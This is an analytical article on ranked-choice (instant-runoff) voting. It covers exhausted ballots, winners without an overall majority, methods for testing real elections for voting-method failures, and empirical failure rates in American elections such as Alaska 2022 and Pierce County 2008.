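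Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a version of the "not actionable" defense when it struck down the seat-allocation rule behind the Dresden case. It held that such effects were unacceptable even though voters could not predict or plan them, because arbitrary results undermine democratic competition even when no one exploits them.

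## Exhausted ballots and winners without a majority of all voters

In August 2022, Peltola won the final round in Alaska with 51.5 percent of the ballots still in the count but only 48.4 percent of all ballots, because the 11,290 ballots that ranked only Begich were exhausted when he was eliminated.

A winner ends with less than half of all votes whenever the number of exhausted ballots exceeds the winner's lead over the runner-up. Peltola led by 5,240, less than half the number of exhausted ballots. If the final margin is 1 percent of all ballots, the winner lacks a majority when slightly more than 1 percent of ballots are exhausted. A majority failure can therefore result from a close race as well as from many incomplete ballots.

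McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, point out that one more round would have given Peltola a majority of all ballots. If Palin had been eliminated, every ballot then counting for her that also ranked Peltola would have gone to Peltola. The 3,652 ballots that ranked Palin first and Peltola second would have been enough alone to bring Peltola to 94,918, slightly over half of all ballots. McCune and Naber don't find this satisfying, because Peltola would have been the only candidate left.

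### How often it happens

Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American elections that went to a second round. In 95 of them (52.2 percent, although their table prints 52.5), the winner had less than half of all votes. The rate was much higher where a cap on rankings kept voters from effectively ranking every candidate. A cap of three does this only if at least five candidates run, because ranking all but one is equivalent to ranking them all.

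| | Elections | Winner below half | Rate | Average share for those winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap prevented a full ranking | 72 | 57 | 79% | 43.9% |
| Full ranking possible | 110 | 38 | 35% | 47.7% |

The most extreme case is the 2010 race for San Francisco's District 10 supervisor, whose winner had 24.3 percent of the vote. The runner-up had even less, so more than half of the ballots were exhausted by the final round. *Comments on A False Majority* (Butler 2019) reports that many candidates ran and that technical limits allowed voters to rank only three. San Francisco has since raised the limit to ten. Among the elections where voters could rank everyone, the lowest winning share was 42.2 percent.

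New America's *The Voting Experience*, a review of research on ranked ballots, says that most American instant-runoff elections produce a winner with a majority of all votes. This is consistent with the 95 failures because the review also counts elections won in the first round. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that there have been at least 100 of those. Adding 100 to their 182 elections would lower the failure rate to about 34 percent.

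### Why ballots exhaust

A ballot can exhaust because the voter chose to rank few candidates, reached a cap on rankings, or marked the ballot incorrectly. Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) "exhaustion" under Instant Runoff Voting*, examined images of more than 600,000 ballots from four elections that allowed three rankings. No winner had more than 46 percent of all votes. The table shows how voters had filled in the exhausted ballots.

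| | Oakland mayor, 2010 | Pierce County executive, 2008 | San Francisco mayor, 2011 | San Leandro mayor, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ballots that exhausted | 11.6% | 10.2% | 27.1% | 9.6% |
| Of these: ranked three different candidates | 48.5% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 17.1% |
| Ranked one or two candidates | 33.5% | 88.2% | 30.7% | 56.5% |
| Ranked the same candidate more than once | 18.0% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 26.4% |

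Only voters who ranked three different candidates could have been limited by the cap. They cast most of the exhausted ballots in San Francisco, where 16 candidates ran, and almost none in Pierce County, where four did. Burnett and Kogan doubt that allowing more rankings would dramatically reduce exhaustion. The Pierce County figures support them, but San Francisco's suggest that a higher cap could reduce it a lot in a race with many candidates. The size of the reduction would depend on how many of those voters would have ranked a fourth candidate, which can't be determined from the ballots. Capped elections also have more candidates by definition, so the gap between 79 and 35 percent overstates the effect of the caps.

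A cap on the number of candidates voters can rank can keep some ballots from counting in the final round without changing who wins. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) tested caps on 1,171 real elections in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* and found that a cap of three or more rarely affected the winner. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) reports that the winner varied with the number of rankings allowed in 25 percent of 168 elections. The two results are compatible if most of the changes occur when voters can rank only one or two candidates.

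Marking errors seem to be the smallest cause of exhausted ballots. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found that nearly 1 in 20 voters mismarks the ballot in a typical ranked race, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study: 1 in 20 voters make ballot mistakes with ranked choice voting*. Most of these ballots still count. Officials reject 0.35 percent of all ballots in the first round and 0.53 percent by the final round, so errors remove fewer than 1 in 500 ballots after the first round. A ballot that ranks one candidate several times is valid, but it exhausts as soon as that candidate is eliminated. Some voters who fill out their ballots this way misunderstood the system, while others may have meant to show strong support.

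Jurisdictions have different rules for ballots with ranking errors. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025), a law review article, argues that they should let voters rank every candidate and should interpret skipped and duplicate rankings so that more ballots reach the final round.

### Could the missing rankings have changed the winner?

In Alaska, Palin would have needed second-choice votes from at least 8,266 (73 percent) of the 11,290 voters who ranked only Begich to overtake Peltola. Of the Begich voters who did rank a second candidate, 64 percent chose Palin. If the others had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,200 votes.

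In New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes in the final round. By then 140,202 ballots had exhausted, so Adams won with 42.9 percent of all ballots. If every exhausted ballot had ranked one of the two, Garcia would have won with 53 percent of those ballots. She seems likely to have done better than that. When Maya Wiley was eliminated just before the final round, 130,384 of her ballots went to Garcia, 49,856 went to Adams, and 74,488 exhausted. If those 74,488 had split between Garcia and Adams in the same proportions, Garcia would have gained about 33,000 votes on Adams. Adams would then have needed about 70 percent of the ballots that had exhausted earlier to win.

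*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) runs simulations of this kind on 110 elections in New York, Alaska and Portland, Oregon. One method fills in each exhausted ballot by copying the pattern of complete ballots with the same first choice. If voters had ranked that way, Garcia probably would have won, and the results of the 2021 Queens borough president's primary and a 2024 Alaska state House race probably would have changed too. When the simulations ignore first choices, the New York results hardly ever change. The method that uses first choices seems more believable, because they are useful evidence about a voter's other opinions. But voters who stop ranking may differ from those with the same favorite who continue.

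New York's limit of five rankings did not cause Garcia's loss. Limiting the simulated ballots to five rankings gave the same result, because so many voters had used fewer than five.

### Is it a fault of the method?

A voter who has no preference between the finalists loses nothing when their ballot is exhausted. If enough voters have no preference, no rule can find a candidate whom most voters support, as Graham-Squire and McCune observe. But if a ballot has only five places, a voter who would have ranked a finalist sixth loses a say in the result. Officials could fix this by removing the cap on rankings.

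Many voters have a preference between the finalists but don't record it. *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries*, a FairVote report by Hutchinson and Mohamud (2025), cites a post-primary survey in which 87 percent of voters who ranked only one candidate said it was the only one they liked. But people who dislike two candidates may still dislike one of them more. Burnett and Kogan think it highly implausible that indifference explains the incomplete ballots in the four elections they studied, because the finalists differed starkly in ideology.

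Lack of information explains some of the missing rankings. New America describes an experiment with San Francisco's 2020 supervisor races in which politically uninformed people used fewer rankings than informed people. Giving them a voter guide narrowed the gap significantly. Voters can also overlook the value of lower rankings if they expect their favorite to reach the final round.

In a 2011 challenge to San Francisco's system, a federal appeals court held that exhausted ballots still count, as votes for losing candidates. This answers the charge that officials discard votes, but it doesn't support the promise that IRV produces majority winners. FairVote's website once claimed that "whoever wins will have done so with more than 50% of the votes," which is true only of the votes left in the final round. Graham-Squire and McCune recommend that even advocates who think majority failures are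 unimportant change their rhetoric.

### Compared with separate runoffs

Before New York adopted IRV, it held a separate runoff if no candidate in a citywide primary reached the required share. Hutchinson and Mohamud report that the 2013 runoff for public advocate cost $13 million and had 7 percent turnout. In the 2021 mayoral primary, 15 percent of ballots were exhausted. The 2013 runoff would have lost as small a share of voters only if first-round turnout had been about 8 percent, which would be very low for a citywide primary.

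People usually judge whether the winner of a two-round runoff has a majority by counting only the second-round votes. If we count only the final-round votes in IRV, every IRV winner has a majority too. If we also count people who voted only in the first round, the winner of a two-round runoff can lack a majority, just as an IRV winner can when we include exhausted ballots.

Advocates chose the 2013 race as an example, and they call it notorious. Turnout need not collapse if the second round coincides with a larger election. Runoff voters know who the finalists are and have time to learn about them, while IRV voters have to rank candidates without knowing who will reach the final. A voter whose ballot exhausts may therefore never have realized which two candidates the choice would come down to, whereas someone who skips a runoff has turned down a clear choice between two people.

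FairVote's *What if Voters Don't Rank all the Candidates?* also compares exhausted ballots with votes for minor candidates in single-choice elections. In the 2025 New York primaries that went beyond the first round, 20.1 percent of ballots ranked neither finalist first, but only 5.6 percent were exhausted. Hutchinson and Mohamud count the difference as votes that IRV saved. This probably overstates the benefit, because some of those voters would have chosen a leading candidate if they could have picked only one.

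### Compulsory rankings

Australia avoids exhaustion in House elections by requiring voters to rank every candidate. In the invented town, this rule would invalidate 21 ballots to keep 6 from exhausting. Most Australians complete their ballots, so the rule invalidates a much smaller share in practice. But some of the extra rankings must come from people with no opinion, and those rankings help produce the final majority.

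A report criticizing ranked-choice voting in Maine blames the method for Australia's higher rate of invalid ballots. Butler objects that Australia also requires people to vote, and that some people who would stay home elsewhere spoil their ballots instead. Comparing Australia with the United States therefore can't show how many invalid ballots result from the rule that voters must rank every candidate.

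### Recent ballots in New York and Alaska

In New York's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, 78 percent of voters ranked at least two candidates and 48 percent used all five places. City & State (2026) reports that a slightly smaller share of voters used ranking than in 2021. But about 5 percent of the mayoral ballots were exhausted, compared with 15 percent in 2021. Zohran Mamdani beat Andrew Cuomo 56 to 44 percent, a large enough margin to give him a majority of all ballots.

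The different field of candidates probably explains the drop in exhausted ballots. Mamdani and Cuomo were the first choices of 80 percent of voters in 2025, while Adams and Garcia were the first choices of 50 percent in 2021. Voters in 2025 could also guess more easily who would reach the final round. Cuomo's supporters tended to rank few other candidates, but their ballots did not exhaust because he was a finalist. Butler found the same in Maine in 2018, where many voters left candidates off but few of their ballots exhausted. The share of voters who rank several candidates is therefore a poor guide to how many ballots exhaust.

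Alaska's 2026 results show a similar pattern. Only a quarter of Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters ranked a second candidate for governor, but he won with 51 percent of first preferences, so second choices didn't affect the result. Huang reports that in the US House race, 57 percent of voters who put a minor candidate first also ranked someone else. The rest ranked no one else, which left Begich with roughly 49 percent of all ballots despite his majority in the final round.

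### Whose ballots exhaust

The Ash Center's *Does Ranked Choice Voting Create Barriers for Minority Voters?* summarizes research by Princeton political scientist Nolan McCarty on New York's 2021 Democratic primaries and Alaska's 2022 elections. New York districts with many Asian or Hispanic residents had consistently high exhaustion rates. Majority-Black districts had lower rates when a Black candidate reached the final round and higher rates otherwise. In Alaska, exhaustion was especially common in areas with many Alaska Natives.

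Hutchinson and Mohamud found a different pattern in 2025. After accounting for income and education, they estimate that voters in districts with more Hispanic residents ranked more candidates for mayor, and that voters in districts with more Black, Hispanic or Asian American residents ranked more for comptroller and public advocate. Voters in districts where residents had less formal education ranked fewer candidates for mayor, but their ballots were more likely to still count in the final round. In every Assembly district, at least 91 percent of voters ranked Mamdani or Cuomo.

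Both sets of findings have sponsors with a stake in the issue. McCarty did his study for the Center for Election Confidence, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, and FairVote campaigns for instant-runoff voting. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because McCarty measured how many ballots were exhausted, while most of FairVote's estimates concern how many candidates voters ranked. McCarty's results for Black-majority districts also suggest that exhaustion depends on who reaches the final round, so a group's rate could change from one election to the next. Neither study can show how individuals voted, so a district with many Hispanic residents may have a high exhaustion rate because of its other voters.

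Evidence on ballot errors is more consistent. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) finds that the share of ballots voided in New York's mayoral primary fell substantially between 2021 and 2025, but that districts with less education still had more errors. NYC Votes, the city's voter education program, reports that under 1 percent of ranked ballots in 2025 had a disqualifying error. These ballots never enter the count, so exhaustion rates exclude them.

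## How to test a real election for failures

Anyone with a cast vote record and some programming skill can test an election for all seven failures. They need to clean the ballots, repeat the official count, compare every pair of candidates, and then search for removals or ballot changes that produce a different winner. Finding one proves the failure, because anyone can repeat the recount. An unsuccessful search rules out a failure only if it covered every possibility, which is easy with three candidates and can be impossible with 35.

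### Clean the ballots and repeat the count

Some voters skip a rank, list a candidate twice or give two candidates the same rank. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* applies the same rules to these ballots in 421 American elections. It keeps only a candidate's first appearance on a ballot, moves later candidates up to fill skipped ranks, and drops a shared rank along with everything below it. It also removes write-in candidates, who together never had more than 1.6 percent of first preferences.

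Using the same counting rules for every election makes comparisons easier, but those rules can differ from local law. For example, Maine stops counting a ballot that skips two ranks in a row, while a rule that ignores skipped ranks would keep counting it. A test of a single election should use the local rules and compare each round's count with the official totals.

Matching the official totals confirms the eliminations and the winner, but not the rankings that the official count never used. Graham-Squire and McCune matched Alaska's published totals for August 2022, but warned that their figures for ballots ranking Palin or Peltola first might be slightly off, because it was unclear how the state had processed some ballots. The second choices on those ballots determine whether Begich was the Condorcet winner. His head-to-head leads were in the thousands, so a few misread ballots wouldn't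 change that result.

Keep the total number of valid ballots, including those that exhaust early, to test for a majority failure.

### Compare every pair of candidates

For each pair of candidates, count the ballots that rank each one above the other, treating unranked candidates as tied for last. Even 35 candidates make only 595 pairs.

The resulting table shows whether the recorded rankings contain a Condorcet failure. If the IRV winner loses any head-to-head comparison, there was also a spoiler effect. If the IRV winner beats everyone in a three-candidate race, the election has no spoiler, upward failure or no-show failure, because each of those requires the candidate eliminated first to beat the winner head-to-head.

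Missing rankings could reverse a comparison only if the "no preference" column is larger than the lead. When it is, a tester can calculate what share of those voters the trailing candidate would have needed to win. The tester can then compare it with the share that candidate received from voters who had the same first choice but did rank at least one of the two candidates.

### Remove losers and recount

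With four or more candidates, an election can have a spoiler even if the Condorcet winner wins, as in the example with Lee, Moss, Reed and Stone. The only sure test is to remove every possible set of losers and recount each time. With ten candidates, there are 511 sets. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations* stops at ten candidates, so it tests only 396 of its 421 elections for spoilers. The 2013 race for mayor of Minneapolis had 35 candidates, which gives about 17 billion sets.

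For very large fields, Graham-Squire and McCune remove each loser and each pair of losers from the full field. They then run the count until ten candidates remain and test that smaller election. In Minneapolis this takes roughly 1,100 recounts. They report no spoiler there, but their search could have missed a larger set of losers whose removal would change the winner.

Testing only the major candidates can give the wrong result. If we remove a major candidate, that candidate's ballots may go to a minor one, who could then outlast someone else. Removing only minor candidates cannot change the winner if together they have fewer first preferences than each major candidate.

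### Change ballots and recount

The remaining failures come from changing the order of elimination. Suppose three candidates remain: W, who wins; R, the runner-up; and E, who is eliminated next. They have w, r and e first preferences. The table shows which ballots to change and what to check afterward.

| Failure | Change | Failure occurs if |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Put W first on more than r − e of R's ballots | E still beats W |
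| No-show | Delete more than r − e ballots ranking R, E, W | E still beats W |
| Downward | Put E above R on more than w − e ballots ranking R, E, W | R keeps more than w first preferences and still beats E |
| Compromise, eliminating R | Put E first on enough ballots ranking R, E, W to leave R last, which takes more than (r − e)/2 and also more than r − w | E beats W |
| Compromise, eliminating W | Put E first on more than w − e ballots ranking R, E, W | R keeps more than w first preferences and E beats R |

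To test for an upward failure, we first move W to the top of ballots that rank R, W, E, because this doesn't change E's lead over W. We then do the same to ballots that list only R, each of which cuts the lead by one, and finally to ballots that rank R, E, W, each of which cuts it by two. If W still wins when we change the ballots in this order, no other choice of ballots will make W lose.

This settles the question for three candidates, even when some voters don't rank all of them. Graham-Squire and McCune wrote that exact conditions for monotonicity and truncation failures were known only for three candidates and complete ballots. According to McCune and Wilson, Graham-Squire has since worked out exact no-show conditions that allow partial ballots. For more than three candidates with partial ballots, no exact test for monotonicity failures is known. Changing a ballot can alter any round,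 so testing only the last three candidates can miss a failure that begins in an earlier round.

Graham-Squire and McCune search across all the candidates with a program that changes ballots in ways likely to produce a failure, then recounts. The program found 21 previously undocumented upward failures in Scottish elections, but they say they cannot guarantee that it finds every failure.

Their published list of compromise failures misses San Francisco's District 7 race, which they list only as a downward failure. If 1,000 of the 3,316 voters who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third had put Nguyen first, Melgar would have been eliminated, and Nguyen would have beaten Engardio by 17,563 votes to 17,169. Those voters would have elected their second choice instead of their third.

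### Pierce County, Washington, 2008

Pierce County elected its county executive by IRV in 2008. After the weakest of the four candidates went out, the ballots were as follows.

| Ranking | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Bunney, Goings, McCarthy | 27,661 |
| Bunney, McCarthy, Goings | 27,375 |
| Bunney only | 63,654 |
| McCarthy, Bunney, Goings | 12,330 |
| McCarthy, Goings, Bunney | 59,502 |
| McCarthy only | 20,376 |
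| Goings, Bunney, McCarthy | 13,602 |
| Goings, McCarthy, Bunney | 44,138 |
| Goings only | 19,687 |

Bunney had 118,690 first preferences, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings 77,427. (Graham-Squire and McCune print 77,417 for Goings in their text, but their table adds up to 77,427.) IRV eliminated Goings, and McCarthy beat Bunney 136,346 to 132,292.

Based on first preferences alone, both kinds of monotonicity failure were possible. Goings had 26.9 percent, above the one-quarter minimum for an upward failure, and McCarthy had 32.0 percent, below the one-third limit for a downward failure. The head-to-head results rule out both.

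| Pair | For the first | For the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy against Bunney | 136,346 | 132,292 | 19,687 |
| McCarthy against Goings | 119,583 | 105,088 | 63,654 |
| Goings against Bunney | 136,929 | 131,020 | 20,376 |

McCarthy beat both rivals head-to-head, so IRV elected the Condorcet winner. An upward or no-show failure among these three candidates would require Goings to beat McCarthy. A downward failure would require Bunney to beat Goings, but Bunney lost to him by 5,909 votes.

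The weakest part of this result is McCarthy's lead of 14,495 over Goings, because 63,654 people voted only for Bunney. Goings would have needed 61 percent of them to overtake McCarthy. Bunney voters who ranked a second candidate split almost evenly, with 50.3 percent choosing Goings, so a reversal seems unlikely.

The election has a compromise failure. The 27,661 voters who ranked Bunney first, Goings second and McCarthy third got their last choice, and some of them could have elected Goings by ranking Goings first.

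| Voters who switch from Bunney to Goings | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14,780 | McCarthy |
| 14,781 | McCarthy and Goings tie for last place |
| 14,782 to 26,481 | Goings |
| 26,482 | McCarthy and Bunney tie for last place |
| 26,483 to 27,661 | McCarthy |

With 15,000 switches, for example, Goings has 92,427 votes and McCarthy has 92,208, so McCarthy is eliminated. Most of McCarthy's ballots then go to Goings, who beats Bunney 151,929 to 116,020. With more than 26,482 switches, Bunney is eliminated instead, and McCarthy beats Goings.

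Whether a test finds a compromise failure depends on how it defines one. *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, a site that reports tests on American, Australian and Scottish ballots, records a failure only if a losing candidate would win when every voter who prefers that candidate to the winner ranks the candidate first. In Pierce County, McCarthy still wins if all 27,661 such voters switch, so this test finds no failure. Graham-Squire and McCune count the election as a failure because they allow any subset of those voters to switch.

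### When officials publish only round totals

Many jurisdictions publish the totals for each round but not the individual ballots. These totals can sometimes rule out monotonicity and no-show failures. For example, none of these failures can occur among the last three candidates if one of them has no more than a sixth of first preferences. The totals could not have ruled them out in Pierce County, because they show where Goings's ballots went but not the second choices of people who voted for Bunney or McCarthy.

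Graham-Squire and McCune collected ballots from election offices' websites, from officials on request, and from FairVote's public collection. New York, San Francisco and Minneapolis account for 99 of their 182 elections. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* links to a public repository with the data and code from a study of about 4,000 ranked elections.

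Blom, Stuckey and Teague had complete ballots from the 2015 New South Wales state election for *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017). They said their method could also work for Australia's federal House of Representatives if officials began scanning its ballots, as a parliamentary committee had recommended.

### How serious a failure is

The fewest ballots that must change to produce a failure and the width of the range that works are more informative than a yes-or-no result. The table gives both for several failures, calculated from the last three candidates' ballots. For upward failures, it uses the most favorable choice of ballots.

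| Election | Failure | Ballots that must change | Fewest, as share of ballots | Width, as share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Downward | 80 to 112 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Downward | 798 to 802 | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| Alaska, August 2022 | No-show | 5,164 to 8,407 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Upward | 437 to 828 | 4.9% | 4.4% |
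| Pierce County, 2008 | Compromise | 14,782 to 26,481 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Burlington, 2009 | Upward | 744 to 1,084 | 8.4% | 3.9% |

The smallest number of voters who must move to cause a failure shows how close the election was to a different result. The width of the range that works shows how precisely voters would have had to coordinate, or how easily the failure could happen by accident. Ward 2's downward failure needs the fewest voters on the list, but it disappears if more than 112 voters move.

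Published figures are often examples rather than the minimum number of ballots needed to cause a failure. Graham-Squire and McCune change 456 ballots to show Ward 2's upward failure, although 437 are enough. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) describes a 2017 by-election in Perth City South in which the winner, Coates, would have lost if 151 people who voted only for Leitch had ranked Coates first and Leitch second. This example proves the failure but gives neither the minimum nor the width.

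#### The true margin of victory

An election's true margin is the fewest ballots that must change, in any way, to elect someone else. News reports usually look only at the final round, where the margin is about half the gap between the last two candidates. But changing an earlier elimination can take far fewer ballots. In an example from Blom and colleagues, 55 voters list only A, 25 rank C then A, 41 rank B then C, and 15 list only C. C is eliminated with 40 votes, and A beats B 80 to 41, so the final-round margin is 20 ballots. The true margin is one ballot, because if one voter who ranked B then C lists only C instead, B is eliminated first and C beats A 81 to 55.

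In the New South Wales seat of Lismore, the final-round margin was 1,173 ballots, but the true margin was 209. The two margins differed in only five of the state's 93 seats.

Finding the true margin means searching through the possible elimination orders, and there are about 6.2 billion of them in a race with 13 candidates. Blom and colleagues' program builds each order backward from a new winner. It calculates the fewest ballot changes that any order with that ending could require, and drops the ending if it has already found a way to change the winner with fewer changes. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) tested the approach on 29 American elections. The program found the margin in San Francisco's 2007 mayoral race, which an earlier program had failed to do in 12 hours.

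Every failure in the table takes at least as many ballots as the true margin. This is because upward, downward and compromise failures all involve changing ballots until someone else wins. No-show failures have the same minimum, because the voters who stay home could instead elect the candidate they prefer by ranking that candidate first.

But an election can still have a failure when its true margin equals its final-round margin. In Burlington, changing 126 ballots would have elected Wright in the final round, while electing Montroll would have taken 215. The true margin was therefore the final-round margin, even though IRV eliminated Montroll, the Condorcet winner.

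*Simpler Than You Think* defines a candidate's "victory gap" as the smallest number of ballots that would have to be added, rather than changed, for the candidate to win, expressed as a percentage of the ballots cast. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich needed 5,164 extra ballots and Palin needed 5,241, so their gaps were 2.74 and 2.78 percent. By this measure, Begich was slightly closer to winning than Palin, although he finished third and she finished second.

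#### Resampled elections

Resampling shows whether a failure would still occur if slightly different people had happened to vote. A computer draws ballots at random from the real election, putting each one back before drawing the next, and tests the new set for the failure. Repeating this many times gives the share of resampled elections with the failure.

Dickerson and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of up to 1,001 ballots from each election to test whether the winner depended on how many candidates voters could rank. In a four-candidate 2014 race for Berkeley's city council, 614 of the samples had the same winner under every limit, 383 had two different winners and 3 had three different winners. The researchers used small samples to save computing time and to look at a worst case.

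Small samples exaggerate the effect of chance in a large election. By a normal approximation, Alaska's Condorcet failure would appear in about 80 percent of samples of 1,001 ballots, but in practically all samples as large as the real electorate. Burlington's upward monotonicity failure would also appear in nearly all full-size samples, but San Francisco's downward monotonicity failure would appear in only about half. Resampling cannot show how voters would have behaved in a different campaign, because every sample uses the same rankings.

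### Out of how many elections?

Suppose a state holds 400 ranked elections. In 200 of them, nobody has a first-round majority. Of those 200, 20 have three strong candidates, and two of those 20 have an upward failure. The failure rate is 0.5 percent of all elections, 1 percent of those without a majority, or 10 percent of those with three strong candidates.

A city can use the first rate to estimate how often to expect a failure if its elections resemble the state's. But that rate falls when the sample includes more two-candidate races or landslides, where no monotonicity failure can happen. The rate for elections without a majority measures how often the method fails when it has to transfer votes. The rate for races with three strong candidates is the most useful to someone expecting such a race, but "strong" has to be defined before anyone looks at the results. Miller calls a three-candidate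 race competitive if the weakest candidate has at least a quarter of first preferences. That cutoff suits tests for upward failures but not every test, because a no-show failure requires only a sixth and a Condorcet failure has no minimum.

The number of elections in the denominator can depend on the test. Graham-Squire and McCune divide Condorcet failures by 181 elections instead of 182, because Ward 2 had no Condorcet winner who could lose. *Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists 567 American elections for its main results and 347 for its monotonicity and strategy tests. Its 1,128 Scottish elections actually had several winners each, and parties often ran more than one candidate, so it also tests a version with one candidate per party.

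Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) compared counting methods on 521 single-seat elections and found that the methods produced different winners more often when an election was closer to a tie. A sample with many close races will therefore probably contain more failures than one with few, even if voters rank candidates in the same way. A failure rate is easier to interpret alongside the number of elections in each group, so that readers can recalculate it with the denominator they need.

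## How often failures appear in recorded ballots

Graham-Squire and McCune tested 182 American elections from 2004 to 2022, all of which went to a second round. Exhausted ballots caused a majority failure in 52 percent of them, but the other failures were rare. The table gives each rate with a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Failure | Elections | Rate | 95 percent interval |
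|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 2 of 181 | 1.1% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Spoiler | 3 of 182 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 4.7% |
| Upward monotonicity | 3 of 182 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 4.7% |
| Downward monotonicity | 2 of 182 | 1.1% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| No-show | 1 of 182 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 3.0% |
| Compromise | 7 of 182 | 3.8% | 1.6% to 7.8% |

Graham-Squire and McCune mention six compromise failures at one point, but they describe seven, which matches the rate in their table. Adding San Francisco's District 7 race, which they list only as a downward failure, would make eight, or 4.4 percent.

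### Eight elections contain every failure

| Election | Failures | Did the Condorcet winner win? |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | Compromise | Yes |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Condorcet, spoiler, upward, compromise | No |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | Compromise | Yes |
| Berkeley council District 2, 2016 | Compromise | Yes |
| Minneapolis Ward 3, 2017 | Compromise | Yes |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Downward, compromise | Yes |
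| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Spoiler, upward, downward, compromise | There was none |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Condorcet, spoiler, upward, no-show, compromise | No |

Burlington, Ward 2 and Alaska account for 13 of the 19 failures in this table, and for 10 of the 11 that are not compromise failures. The six published rates add up to nearly 10 percent, but only 4.4 percent of the elections had any of these failures, because some had more than one. This overlap is expected, because with three strong candidates a spoiler, an upward failure and a no-show failure can each occur only if the candidate eliminated first would have beaten the winner head-to-head.

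In the other five elections, IRV elected the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, 2,400 voters who preferred Rebecca Kaplan to the winner, Jean Quan, could have elected Kaplan by moving her to first place on their ballots. In the same way, 130 voters in Berkeley could have replaced Davila with Armstrong-Temple, and 370 voters in Minneapolis's Ward 3 could have replaced Fletcher with Bildsoe. Each group would have elected someone who lost to the actual winner head-to-head. People who think the Condorcet winner should win have no objection to these results, though they might worry that voters could have changed them.

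Only Burlington, Ward 2 and Alaska also meet the stricter test for a compromise failure, in which everyone who prefers the losing candidate to the winner must switch. Counting only those three elections lowers the compromise rate from 3.8 to 1.6 percent.

### How precise the American rates are

Two Condorcet failures in 181 elections are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The observed rate is 1.1 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 0.13 to 3.9 percent. At the observed rate, a city that holds ten elections that go to a second round has about a 10 percent chance of at least one Condorcet failure. Across the interval, that chance ranges from about 1 percent to 33 percent.

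Condorcet failures are so few that one election can change their rate substantially. Without Alaska's special election, the rate in the full database would be 0.6 percent instead of 1.1 percent. An earlier analysis of 147 of the same elections found only one Condorcet failure, in Burlington.

The intervals also apply to future elections only if those elections resemble the past ones, and the database mixes different kinds of elections. New York City supplied 41 of the 182, all from 2021 and none of them a general election. The Burlington and Alaska elections were contests between parties in which one candidate stood politically between two others. A state that has three strong parties and adopts IRV for general elections might see center squeezes more often than these figures indicate, but the database has too few elections of that kind to estimate how much more often.

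All the published rates except the Condorcet rate are minimums, because the searches used to find failures can miss cases, as the search for compromise failures did in San Francisco.

Even an exact test uses only the rankings that voters recorded. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, found that across 430 single-seat elections, an average of 41.8 percent of voters ranked one candidate and 26.4 percent filled every place. If everyone ranked a single candidate, every counting method would elect the same person and no test would find a Condorcet failure. Calia and colleagues suspect that the many short ballots help explain why the methods agreed more often than expected.

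*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) reduces each election to its last three candidates and checks whether the IRV winner had the fewest first and second places combined. On the ballots as cast, this happened in 2 of 401 American elections and none of 325 Australian ones. When the researchers filled in each one-candidate ballot by copying the pattern of complete ballots with the same first choice, the counts rose to 9 American and 11 Australian elections. Electing such a winner does not meet any of the seven definitions of failure, and the added rankings are guesses. But the increase suggests that low failure rates may partly reflect incomplete ballots.

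### Larger American collections

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined 538 American ranked elections. Of these, 510 were for public office between 2004 and 2024, and 28 chose officers of the American Psychological Association. All but two had a Condorcet winner.

The exceptions are Minneapolis's Ward 2 and the 2022 school board race in Oakland's District 4. In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The county registrar announced that Hutchinson had beaten Resnick by 256 votes, 43 fewer than in Todd and Volić's count. The two counts must treat some ballots differently, and the 43-vote difference is almost as large as Manigo's margin over Hutchinson, which completes the cycle. The cycle may therefore depend on the rules for skipped or duplicate rankings.

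Todd and Volić discuss two Condorcet failures, in Burlington and Alaska. If their collection contains no others, the rate is 2 in 536, or 0.4 percent, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.3 percent. This rate is not evidence that IRV has done better since 2022, because both failures were already among the 182 elections. The larger collection, which comes from a FairVote repository, also includes one-sided races, which lower the rate. Calia and colleagues, who used the same repository, mention one such race, the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in Hawaii, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders had withdrawn.

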